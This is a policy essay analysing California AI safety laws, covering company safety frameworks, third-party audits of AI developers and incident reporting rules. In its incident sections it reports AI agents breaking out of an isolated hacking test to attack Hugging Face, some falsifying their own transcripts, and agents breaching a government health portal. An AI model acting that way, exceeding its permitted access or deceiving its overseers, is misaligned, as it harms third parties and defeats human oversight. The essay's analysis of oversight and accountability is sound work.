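The frameworks that companies had published by late 2025 were mostly thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored those of twelve developers and found a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices already in use among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, so higher scores were already possible. The assessment also found commitments so vague that readers could not tell whether companies had kept them. It acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

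Frameworks had become fuller by July 2026 but still had "weak teeth", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of ratings by a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. SB 1047's rule about objective wording would have helped with the missing thresholds but done little about decision-making, because the bill did not require anyone to have the authority to stop a release.

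A numerical threshold at least lets outsiders see a breach. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Elon Musk's xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project. The company argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, and no one outside xAI could decide whether that exception was legitimate.

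Google's case was less clear. The company commits in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on it. She has no proof, and Google's framework gave outsiders no way to get it.

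The best-documented dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released the same month. OpenAI's risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls for safeguards when the company makes heavy internal use of a model with "High" cybersecurity capability. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their research. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without those safeguards and might therefore have broken SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

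OpenAI denied it, saying that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, called the framework's existing wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions. It also acknowledged that OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy, and that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for the formal report on safeguards against such risks.

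The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have settled any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The argument returned in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now. A more serious question was whether the models had reached the "Critical" level, at which OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Several experts thought they had. Johnston agreed but conceded that the definition left room for dispute, because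 it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and those used in the attack might not qualify. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* that OpenAI did not answer whether the models had reached that level, and said a review was under way. A vague condition for stopping is a serious weakness because the company has to interpret it during an emergency, when stopping would be expensive.

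It is also unclear which of a company's promises SB 53 makes binding. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's commitments as legally binding, but in July she called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, while its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher writes that the compliance framework defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework, perhaps because the institute also counts the voluntary policy.

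A company that is legally bound by its promises has a reason to promise less in the legal document. SB 1047 would have limited this by requiring the protocol to specify protections that amounted to reasonable care, so a list of risk levels without safeguards would not have been enough. Above that minimum, a company would still have had reason to leave out any commitment it might later find inconvenient.

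### Whether the protocol would have exposed, corrected or penalized failures

SB 1047 would have exposed changes to a company's safety protocol more reliably than failures to follow it. Companies would have had to publish material revisions within 30 days, which would have made quiet changes difficult but not impossible, because the company decided what was material and what to redact. A company that ignored its protocol without changing it would have had nothing new to publish. Under SB 53, enforcement in such cases depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). SB 1047 would have added a yearly outside audit and the signed statement, but both could have come long after a release.

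The bill did better at requiring correction, at least on paper. Suppose GPT-5.3-Codex had been a covered model and OpenAI's protocol had contained the disputed safeguards. If the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI would have failed to write rules that a third party could readily check. If it clearly meant what the Midas Project thought, OpenAI would have failed to follow its own protocol. The company could have avoided a violation only by showing that its own reading was the obvious one, which would have been difficult after it admitted the wording was ambiguous. But nobody had the power under the bill to settle the dispute before the release, so OpenAI could still have launched the model on schedule and argued afterwards.

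A developer would have been more certain to face penalties for breaking its protocol than for writing a weak one. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered how closely it followed its protocol and how the protocol compared with those of its rivals. The bill would also have banned false or misleading statements about the protocol, but only if they violated another provision of state law. An unhealthy culture would not have been a violation in itself. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, he blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. The claims described in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) rely on public nuisance and a ban on unfair business practices, both of which can apply to a company whether or not it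 has a framework.

The protocol would have done least to reduce pressure from rivals. Every covered developer would have needed one, but the bill did not require them all to run the same tests. In the example of the unfinished test, a competitor whose protocol never included that form of the fine-tuning test could have released its model on time without amending the protocol.

### Standards set by the state

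The GovOps report recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards that all AI companies must follow, Random Lengths News reported. The standards would also cover security and transparency and would refer to national and international standards, according to CalMatters. Licensed independent verification organizations would turn the state's standards into testing procedures and send the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

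Financial accounting already works similarly. Gallagher points out that a nonprofit with technical expertise, rather than the companies themselves, writes the accounting rules that auditors check American companies against. A federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. Gillian Hadfield, one of the experts who advised on the GovOps report, had earlier proposed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that governments set the outcomes for AI safety and license private bodies to develop the methods. Such a system answers the objection that audits alone can only confirm that a company followed its own rules, even if those rules are empty.

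The strongest objection is that the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose good standards. For this reason, Dean Ball, who proposed regulating companies instead of models, considers it arguably a strength that SB 53 is not prescriptive. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies verify the companies' claims, and they think California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. One of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic. The evidence on frameworks so far favors having someone other than the companies set at least a minimum standard, but it comes largely from advocacy groups and does not show that the state would write better tests.

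Under the GovOps report, companies would also have to demonstrate that they could shut their models down. State officials could order an immediate halt if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model. The company could challenge the order in court but would have to comply in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed, according to UA.News.

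If the state's baseline had included the fine-tuning test, the managers in the earlier example could not have removed it by amending their protocol, and their competitor would have had to run it too. They could still have shortened the test if the baseline had left it out, as SB 1047 would have allowed.

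## The yearly outside audit

From January 1, 2026, SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to hire a third-party auditor each year to check its compliance with section 22603, which contains the duties on security, shutdown, the safety and security protocol, testing, signed statements and incident reports. Subdivision (e) of that section of the enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), sets out the audit rules.

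### From the contract to the published report

The developer would have chosen the auditor, negotiated the contract and fee, and been free to hire a different auditor the following year. The bill required the audit to be independent and consistent with "best practices for auditors", but defined neither term.

Unlike the yearly signed statement, the audit would have been required whether or not the model was in commercial or public use. The research lab that used its $400 million model only to design a successor would have needed an audit every year. For a model that outsiders never see, the audit was the only regular outside check in the bill.

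The auditor would have had a right to unredacted materials "as necessary". These plainly included the full protocol, its revision history and the test results. It is less clear that the right covered interviews with engineers or a chance to run the model. An auditor could have argued that assessing internal controls requires talking to staff, but a reluctant company might have handed over only documents. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a more recent proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), would explicitly give auditors access to the inside of the model, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and staff interviews. To protect secrets, some auditors might read the most sensitive material only on the company's premises.

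Much of the auditor's work would have been comparing the protocol with the records. If a protocol required three outside virologists to spend 40 hours each trying to get dangerous instructions from the model, the auditor would have looked for three contracts, three sets of time sheets and the transcripts. If one virologist had worked only 22 hours, the report would have had to include that as an instance of noncompliance. The bill required objective wording, and without it the auditor might have had no specific hours or documents to count.

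Section 22603 also contained duties of reasonable care, so a proper audit would have had to go beyond checking whether the company followed its own rules. If the virologists had all worked the 40 hours the protocol required but the protocol ignored cyberattacks, a conscientious auditor would have had to address the gap. But the bill did not require an overall opinion on whether the company had complied, so a timid auditor could have described the developer's steps at length and avoided the judgment.

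The report had to contain a detailed assessment of the developer's steps to comply and of its internal controls, any instances of noncompliance, any recommendations for improvement, and the lead auditor's signature. The developer then had to publish a copy, which it could redact on the same grounds as the protocol, and send the same redacted copy to the attorney general, who could ask for the full report. The bill set no deadline for publication. The developer had to keep the full report for as long as the model was available to the public, plus five years, so it is unclear how long a company had to keep a report on a model it never released.

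The auditor did not have to check whether the internal channel for employees' complaints worked, because that channel was in a different section of the bill. This is a strange omission for an audit meant to examine internal controls, since an engineer's complaint is often the first sign that a control has failed.

### Evidence that a safety officer has power

The bill also required the auditor to provide a "detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance". No other provision dealt so directly with the company's internal workings. A letter of appointment would prove that someone had been designated, but empowerment is harder to prove, and the bill did not define it. An auditor with good access could still have looked at several kinds of evidence.

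| Evidence | Suggests real power | Suggests only a title |
|---|---|---|
| Records of release decisions | Some objections changed a date or a safeguard | Every objection ended in a waiver, often the same day |
| Reporting line and pay | The officer reports to the chief executive or the board | The head of product sets the officer's pay and can dismiss the officer |
| Timing of information | The officer sees raw test results before the company announces a launch | The officer gets a summary after the announcement |
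| Staff and computing power | The safety team can start a test on its own budget | The team borrows computing power from the group whose model it is testing |
| Changes to the protocol | A change needs the officer's written consent | Managers change the protocol and tell the officer afterwards |

Suppose a company made 14 release decisions in a year and its safety officer objected in writing to four of them. The company delayed two of those launches, by 9 and 20 days, and went ahead with the third on time but with an extra safeguard. The chief executive overruled the officer on the fourth and signed a page of reasons. The officer therefore has some power over releases, but not a veto.

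A company with 14 releases and no objections is harder to judge. Perhaps nothing went wrong, or perhaps the officer had learned not to object. The auditor would need to ask the people who ran the tests what problems they had found, then trace how far up those problems were reported. If six testers described serious faults and none appeared in the officer's files, reports of the faults were not reaching the officer. In the story by Hendrycks and colleagues about the reluctant risk officer, the signature on the release would have looked like approval, and only the messages from the days before would have shown an objection.

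The audit would not have measured safety culture. A company could have satisfied every requirement of section 22603 while its leaders mocked the safety team in meetings, and an auditor would have had no noncompliance to report. An auditor who noticed the mockery could perhaps have mentioned it as evidence that the officer lacked authority. Companies would also have learned what auditors look for, and could have delayed two unimportant releases a year to make the officer look powerful.

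Brundage and colleagues would go further than SB 1047 and have auditors examine a company's safety decisions, information security and internal use of AI as a whole. They argue that a sound test of one model can lead to a wrong conclusion about the company that runs it. But their proposal also suggests that yearly audits suited this part of SB 1047 rather well. They recommend periodic deep assessments for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. They would add extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Who can stop a launch probably changes less often than the model does. An auditor's finding about the model's safeguards, however, might be out of date within days, and SB 1047 did not require a new audit when that happened.

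The same proposal grades audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. The lowest matches the best current practice. The next, in which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements, is a near-term goal for the leading developers. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and Brundage and colleagues say that the top two levels are not yet feasible. A developer determined to deceive its auditor in 2026 might therefore have succeeded even if the auditor was honest and competent. Several of the contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models or promote audits, and their admission about the limits of audits is more believable because they have some interest in a larger market for such work.

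### Who chooses and pays

California's Government Operations Agency would have had until January 1, 2027, to issue binding audit rules, a full year after the duty to hire an auditor began. A developer could have finished its first audit before any rules existed. The rules had to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits, follow federal guidance at a minimum and pass a new state board. The agency would then have issued rules every year. (The audit clause actually refers to the wrong subdivision, the one on computing thresholds, but a court would probably have read past the mistake.)

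The auditor's independence would have depended on rules the agency had not yet written. The agency might have banned auditors from selling other services to their clients, or required a second auditor to repeat some of the work. It would have had more difficulty assigning auditors itself, because the bill required the developer to "retain" one.

An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to please it. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reported. The pressure is worse in a small market, where there may be no new client to replace one that leaves. An auditor with four clients that each pay $3 million loses a quarter of its income if it offends one and that client leaves.

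A company can supply an investigator with access to its models as well as money. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR softened its findings. But an investigator who needs that much access from the company under investigation can examine only as much as the company allows, and a rule that covered only fees would leave that dependence in place.

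### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether auditors report truthfully when hired and paid by the company they audit comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment there. The plants hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors' reports went to the state regulator. SB 1047 would also have let developers hire and pay their own auditors.

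The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants, and put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. In back-checks, independent engineers returned to some of the plants without warning the auditor and measured the same pollution again. In the second year, auditors under the new system earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

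Under the old system, in which plants chose their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). Back-checks found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a handful of dishonest firms can't explain the difference. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the normal variation between plants, and the drop came mainly from the worst polluters. An audit that a company cannot influence can evidently change its behavior, at least when a regulator reads the results and has the power to punish.

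Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, since California could collect a fee from each covered developer and pay the auditors itself. Random assignment would be harder because so few people are qualified. If five organizations can audit a frontier developer, but two have worked for the company and a third employs its former staff, only two remain for the state to choose from.

A second evaluator could have back-checked tests of a model by repeating a sample of them and comparing the scores. SB 1047 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them. The company would also have had to keep a copy of the model exactly as it was during the original test, which the bill did not expressly require. An evaluator could not back-check a judgment about a safety officer's power in the same way, because two honest auditors might interview the same people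 and disagree.

Gujarat also had a numerical legal limit, which made false reports easy to recognize. An auditor who wrote down 140 where the engineers measured 310 was plainly wrong. It would be harder to tell whether an auditor who called an AI developer's safeguards reasonable was lenient, mistaken or right, so a state that copied only the back-checks would catch fewer false reports about AI than Gujarat did about smoke.

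The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It is still strong evidence against the design in SB 1047, which had the developer choose and pay its auditor and postponed everything else. In the design's favor, financial audits work in much the same way, and California had no body able to assign AI auditors in 2026. But financial auditing in the United States has a regulator that inspects the auditors, and Brundage and colleagues think AI needs an equivalent. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to clients, to work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop for favorable treatment, and to wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. They call for urgent study of other ways to pay auditors.

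### An audit of the shortened test

The audit's value is easier to judge in the example of the company that shortened its fine-tuning test ten days before a launch. Suppose the auditor arrived 200 days later.

The auditor would have found the change, because the developer had to keep dated records of revisions. A good auditor would have asked who approved it and learned that the head of product did so by email while the head of safety was traveling. The amendment might have been valid under the company's own procedure, so the auditor might have found no violation there. But the report would have had to address the head of safety's lack of power, and at least some of that finding should have survived redaction, since it reveals no trade secrets or instructions for making a weapon. SB 1047's other disclosure rules could easily have missed this kind of failure. The audit would have revealed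 it, but only after the model had been in public use for more than half a year.

Nothing in the bill required the company to act on the auditor's report. The auditor had to identify noncompliance and could recommend improvements, but the company could have ignored the recommendations. The auditor could not delay a release and did not have to report serious findings to the attorney general. A developer found to be violating the law already had a duty to stop, but one found only to have a weak safety officer could have changed nothing and received the same finding the next year.

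Ignoring the report would have been risky, however. In a lawsuit, a court could have considered how rigorously the developer managed its risks, and an unanswered warning from its own auditor would have hurt its case. The attorney general could also have sued over any violation in the report and over an auditor's intentional or reckless breach of the audit rules, though an auditor who was merely too trusting would have faced less risk. Both kinds of lawsuit would have required someone in the attorney general's office to suspect a problem and ask for the full report.

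The audit was aimed most directly at one of the six failures, the lack of an independent check on the company's claims. It would also have given managers reason to expect that someone would read the file if they overrode their own rules. It could not have relieved the pressure to match a competitor's launch date. If both companies had used lenient auditors, the audits might even have certified them while they did too little.

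### Regulating auditors without requiring audits

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first included a weaker requirement for independent audits, starting in 2030. The legislature removed it in response to the bill's opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law now requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. They must also report how much outside evaluators were involved before a release, though a developer that used none could comply by reporting that.

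In 2025, researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI policy, developed frameworks for third-party reviews of whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*. Such a review is close to the core of the audit that SB 1047 would have required starting a few months later.

Illinois went further than California by requiring yearly audits from 2028 under its SB 315. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI welcomes independent verification in Illinois as an addition to the disclosure laws in California and New York, and lists "independent, objective audits" among the elements on which states should agree. But there may not be enough auditors. Bramwell (2026) observes in the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. SB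 1047 would have run into this problem two years earlier, with less time to prepare.

California approached the matter from the other side and began with the auditors. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that regulate who may audit AI but do not oblige any company to have an audit. As a legal guide on Mondaq explains, AB 1405 bans unregistered auditors from 2029. It covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Auditors may not:

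- take work where a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity
- evaluate their own earlier work
- assign a person who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company within the past 12 months

The auditors' reports must describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards, what it must fix and what the audit could not establish. The state can remove a violator from the register. These rules are much more precise than anything in SB 1047, but they let a company choose and pay its auditor.

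SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above registration. An auditor that proves its expertise in assessing AI risk can become a state-credentialed independent verification organization. It must then report every year on its methods and on any funding that bears on its independence. The version of the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July 2026 (*SB 813*, 2026) would have had a new state commission write both a minimum standard and an advanced one. The final law gives that work to the Government Operations Agency. Senator McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible.

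Companies that volunteer for an audit under SB 813 get a legal benefit. If someone sues a company over harm caused by a model, the fact that it had the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That might attract careful companies, but careless ones have less reason to pay for a report that could record their carelessness, and SB 813 doesn't require them to get one.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom shortened their timetable. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gave the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for verification organizations, eight months earlier than the legislature had required. The register of auditors must open by December 1, 2027. Newsom also asked for advice on two stronger ideas. One was to place verification organizations inside the laboratories of all large developers, where they would carry out periodic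 audits. The other was to have outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must already file. An on-site auditor would learn of a shortened test sooner than one who came once a year, but working alongside the people who shortened it could make the auditor less independent.

The GovOps report, published two months later, recommends making verification mandatory. The state could revoke the license of a verification organization that lost its independence or expertise. According to CalMatters, the report also recommends that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors. This comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, though assignment alone would not reproduce the central payment and the back-checks. Verification organizations would also give regulators their unredacted findings, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general would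 have had to ask for them.

Some of the largest developers now support a legal duty of this kind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that frontier models should undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party, as aircraft do, and that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's accompanying proposal would also have the outside evaluator publish a review that covers whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. SB 1047 gave nobody outside the attorney general's office the task of reviewing redactions. Under Anthropic's proposal, however, the developer would still hire the evaluator.

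The remaining obstacle, which Illinois also faces, is a shortage of qualified auditors. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues conclude that California must strengthen the group of organizations able to evaluate frontier models. Licensing alone will not make more auditors qualified. Until there are more qualified auditors, the state will have to choose between assigning those who have worked for the companies and those who have never had inside access to a frontier model.

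## Reporting safety incidents within 72 hours

Incident reports would have reached the state much sooner than an auditor's findings. SB 1047 would have given a developer 72 hours to tell the attorney general about each "artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting its covered model or a derivative it controlled. This report was the only document the bill would have required a developer to send because something had gone wrong.

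### What counted as an incident

The enrolled text from the California Legislature defines an incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by means of any of the following:

- A covered model or derivative acts on its own, other than at a user's request.
- Someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorized access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), or the weights escape or become public by accident.
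- Technical or administrative controls fail critically, including controls on who can modify the model.
- Someone uses the model without authorization to cause or enable critical harm.

The clause on controls deals most directly with how a company runs. For example, a company might require two people to approve any change to a model's safeguards, then discover that for four months one person could approve a change alone. An administrative control has failed, even though no outsider has broken in and the model has done nothing unusual. If someone had used the gap to remove a safeguard against biological weapons, the company would probably have had to report it. The bill did not define a "critical" failure, so a company could have argued that a gap nobody used did not qualify.

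Without the condition about risk, the clause on autonomous behavior would have covered an AI agent that opened the wrong file. If a company ran a million agent tasks a month and one in 10,000 ended in something nobody requested, it would have had to report 100 events a month, most of them trivial. The condition would have filtered these out, but it would have required the company to judge how an event affected the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

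The wording could also cover some near misses. Read literally, it includes an event that makes critical harm through theft more likely, even if nothing has been stolen yet. A company could have preferred a narrower reading, in which the theft must happen first, but the bill's instruction that courts interpret it liberally favors the broader one.

The 72 hours would have begun when the developer learned of an incident or had enough information to reasonably believe one had occurred. If an engineer found strong evidence of a stolen model at 9 a.m. on Monday and the security team confirmed the theft on Friday, the report would have been due at 9 a.m. on Thursday. A company therefore could not have delayed its report on the grounds that its investigation was unfinished. But the bill did not specify whose knowledge counted, whether the company had to follow up on the report, or what the report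 had to contain, so a single paragraph might have been enough.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on July 11–13, according to the company's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents had probably done it, and said so publicly the next day.

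OpenAI was testing the ability of the agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, to carry out cyberattacks. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the researchers had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and relied on isolating the agents from the internet. The isolation failed. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved took part in the attack, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a commentary from the legal research institute LawAI.

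SB 1047 would have applied only if at least one of the models was a covered model or a derivative of one. LawAI points out that public data does not show whether the unreleased model, which was mainly responsible, took more than 10^26 operations to train. If at least one model qualified, the reporting duty would have applied even during an evaluation.

Two of the four clauses fit the attack. The agents were acting other than at a user's request, since nobody had asked them to break into another company. The controls meant to isolate them had also failed, which very likely counts as a critical failure. The clause on weights fits less well because the published accounts describe agents reaching outside systems, not a copy of the model leaving OpenAI. The clause on unauthorized use also fits less well because it requires critical harm or material help toward it.

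The risk condition is harder to apply, though the attack probably met it. Arnold and Llerena describe limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. But the bill set no minimum size for the increase in risk, and for three days hundreds of agents able to break into other companies' systems were operating outside the limits OpenAI had set. Serious damage was surely more likely then than if the isolation had held. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could still have argued that the attack revealed an existing danger without adding to it.

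An official enforcing SB 1047 would have needed to establish what OpenAI knew and when, because the reporting deadline depended on it. If OpenAI first had enough evidence on July 20, its report would have been due on July 23. If Hugging Face's announcement gave it enough evidence, the deadline would have been July 19, and if its staff recognized the problem on the first day of the attack, it would have been July 14. The outside investigators OpenAI let in could not settle this because, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew and when.

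If the 72 hours had started on July 20, the state might not have received its report until July 23, a week after Hugging Face announced the attack and two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in it. The bill would not have brought the news sooner in this case, but it would have required disclosure, which matters more for a company less willing to publish.

### The narrower rule in SB 53

California had an incident-reporting law in force in July 2026, but the state concluded that it did not cover the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

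SB 53 also lists four kinds of incident. Three of them require actual harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The catastrophic risk must be a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A developer would therefore not have to tell California that a foreign government had stolen a frontier model if the theft harmed nobody.

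The remaining category covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The exclusion covers only tests meant to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so KQED was too broad in reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably meets the requirement that the conduct occur outside such a test. They were less sure about deception, since in July it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. LawAI later reported that some agents had falsified their own transcripts, which strengthens the case for deception. Arnold and Llerena think the increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to satisfy.

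The definition was broader in an earlier version of SB 53, but lawmakers weakened the requirement to report hacking so that it applied only when physical harm occurred, according to the San Francisco Public Press. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a 72-hour limit, as METR notes. It defines incidents in the same words as California's law, according to Arnold and Llerena, so New York will get faster reports of the same rare events.

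| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Must harm have occurred? | Not if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Yes, except for some deception by a model |
| Deadline | 72 hours after knowledge or reasonable belief | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |
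| Required contents | None specified | Date, reasons the event qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use |
| What the recipient must do | Nothing specified | Review developers' reports and produce an anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
| Hugging Face attack | Probably reportable, most likely by July 23 | Not reportable, according to the state |

If the attack had qualified under SB 53, OpenAI's report would have been due by August 4. OpenAI did report it to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. But LawAI notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May, in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of their own packages. LawAI suspects that unclear wording was partly responsible, since the EU's definition of a "serious incident" predates its rules on general-purpose models.

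Better drafting may take time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable incident under a federal cybersecurity law passed in 2022. LawAI proposes that California list events anyone can observe, such as a model getting past its developer's controls or carrying out an autonomous cyberattack, and require a report whether or not harm follows. SB 1047's clause on failed controls comes close to this, but its risk condition would still have required the difficult judgment.

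### A breach that went unnoticed

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI discovered this in August and reported it in September.

If SB 1047 had applied and the breach had qualified, a September report would have met the 72-hour limit only if OpenAI had discovered the breach on August 29 or later. Even a report filed within an hour of discovery would have come at least a month after the access began. The deadline runs from when the company learns of an incident, so it cannot shorten the time before discovery.

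The bill did not expressly require developers to look for incidents. Its duties on cybersecurity and reasonable care would have implied some monitoring, and an auditor could have criticized a company that did none. But a developer that watched its agents closely would have found, and had to report, more incidents than one that rarely checked. LawAI wants a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures so that companies do not benefit from failing to check.

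OpenAI has asked for something similar. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. Such a rule would have covered the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. It might have covered the Australian breach too, if that happened during training or evaluation.

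### How aviation learns from near misses

In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. United's warning might have saved them, but there was no system for sharing it with other airlines.

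In 1976, NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and alerts the people who can fix a hazard. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

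Pilots can admit mistakes to NASA fairly safely because it has no power to fine them, and NASA is responsible for reading the reports and passing on the lessons. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine safety-critical industries, treats anonymity, enforcement and what happens after a report as separate design choices. A law can set a strict deadline and still get these choices wrong.

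SB 1047 would have covered some near misses, since a failed control could be reportable before it hurt anyone, but it otherwise had little in common with aviation reporting. Only developers had to report, and the bill gave victims no channel for reporting, even though they may learn of an incident first. Hugging Face announced the July attack four days before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues want AI to adopt the kind of adverse event reporting used in healthcare and transportation. They would collect reports from downstream users as well as developers, because many dangers become visible only once people use a model. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents.

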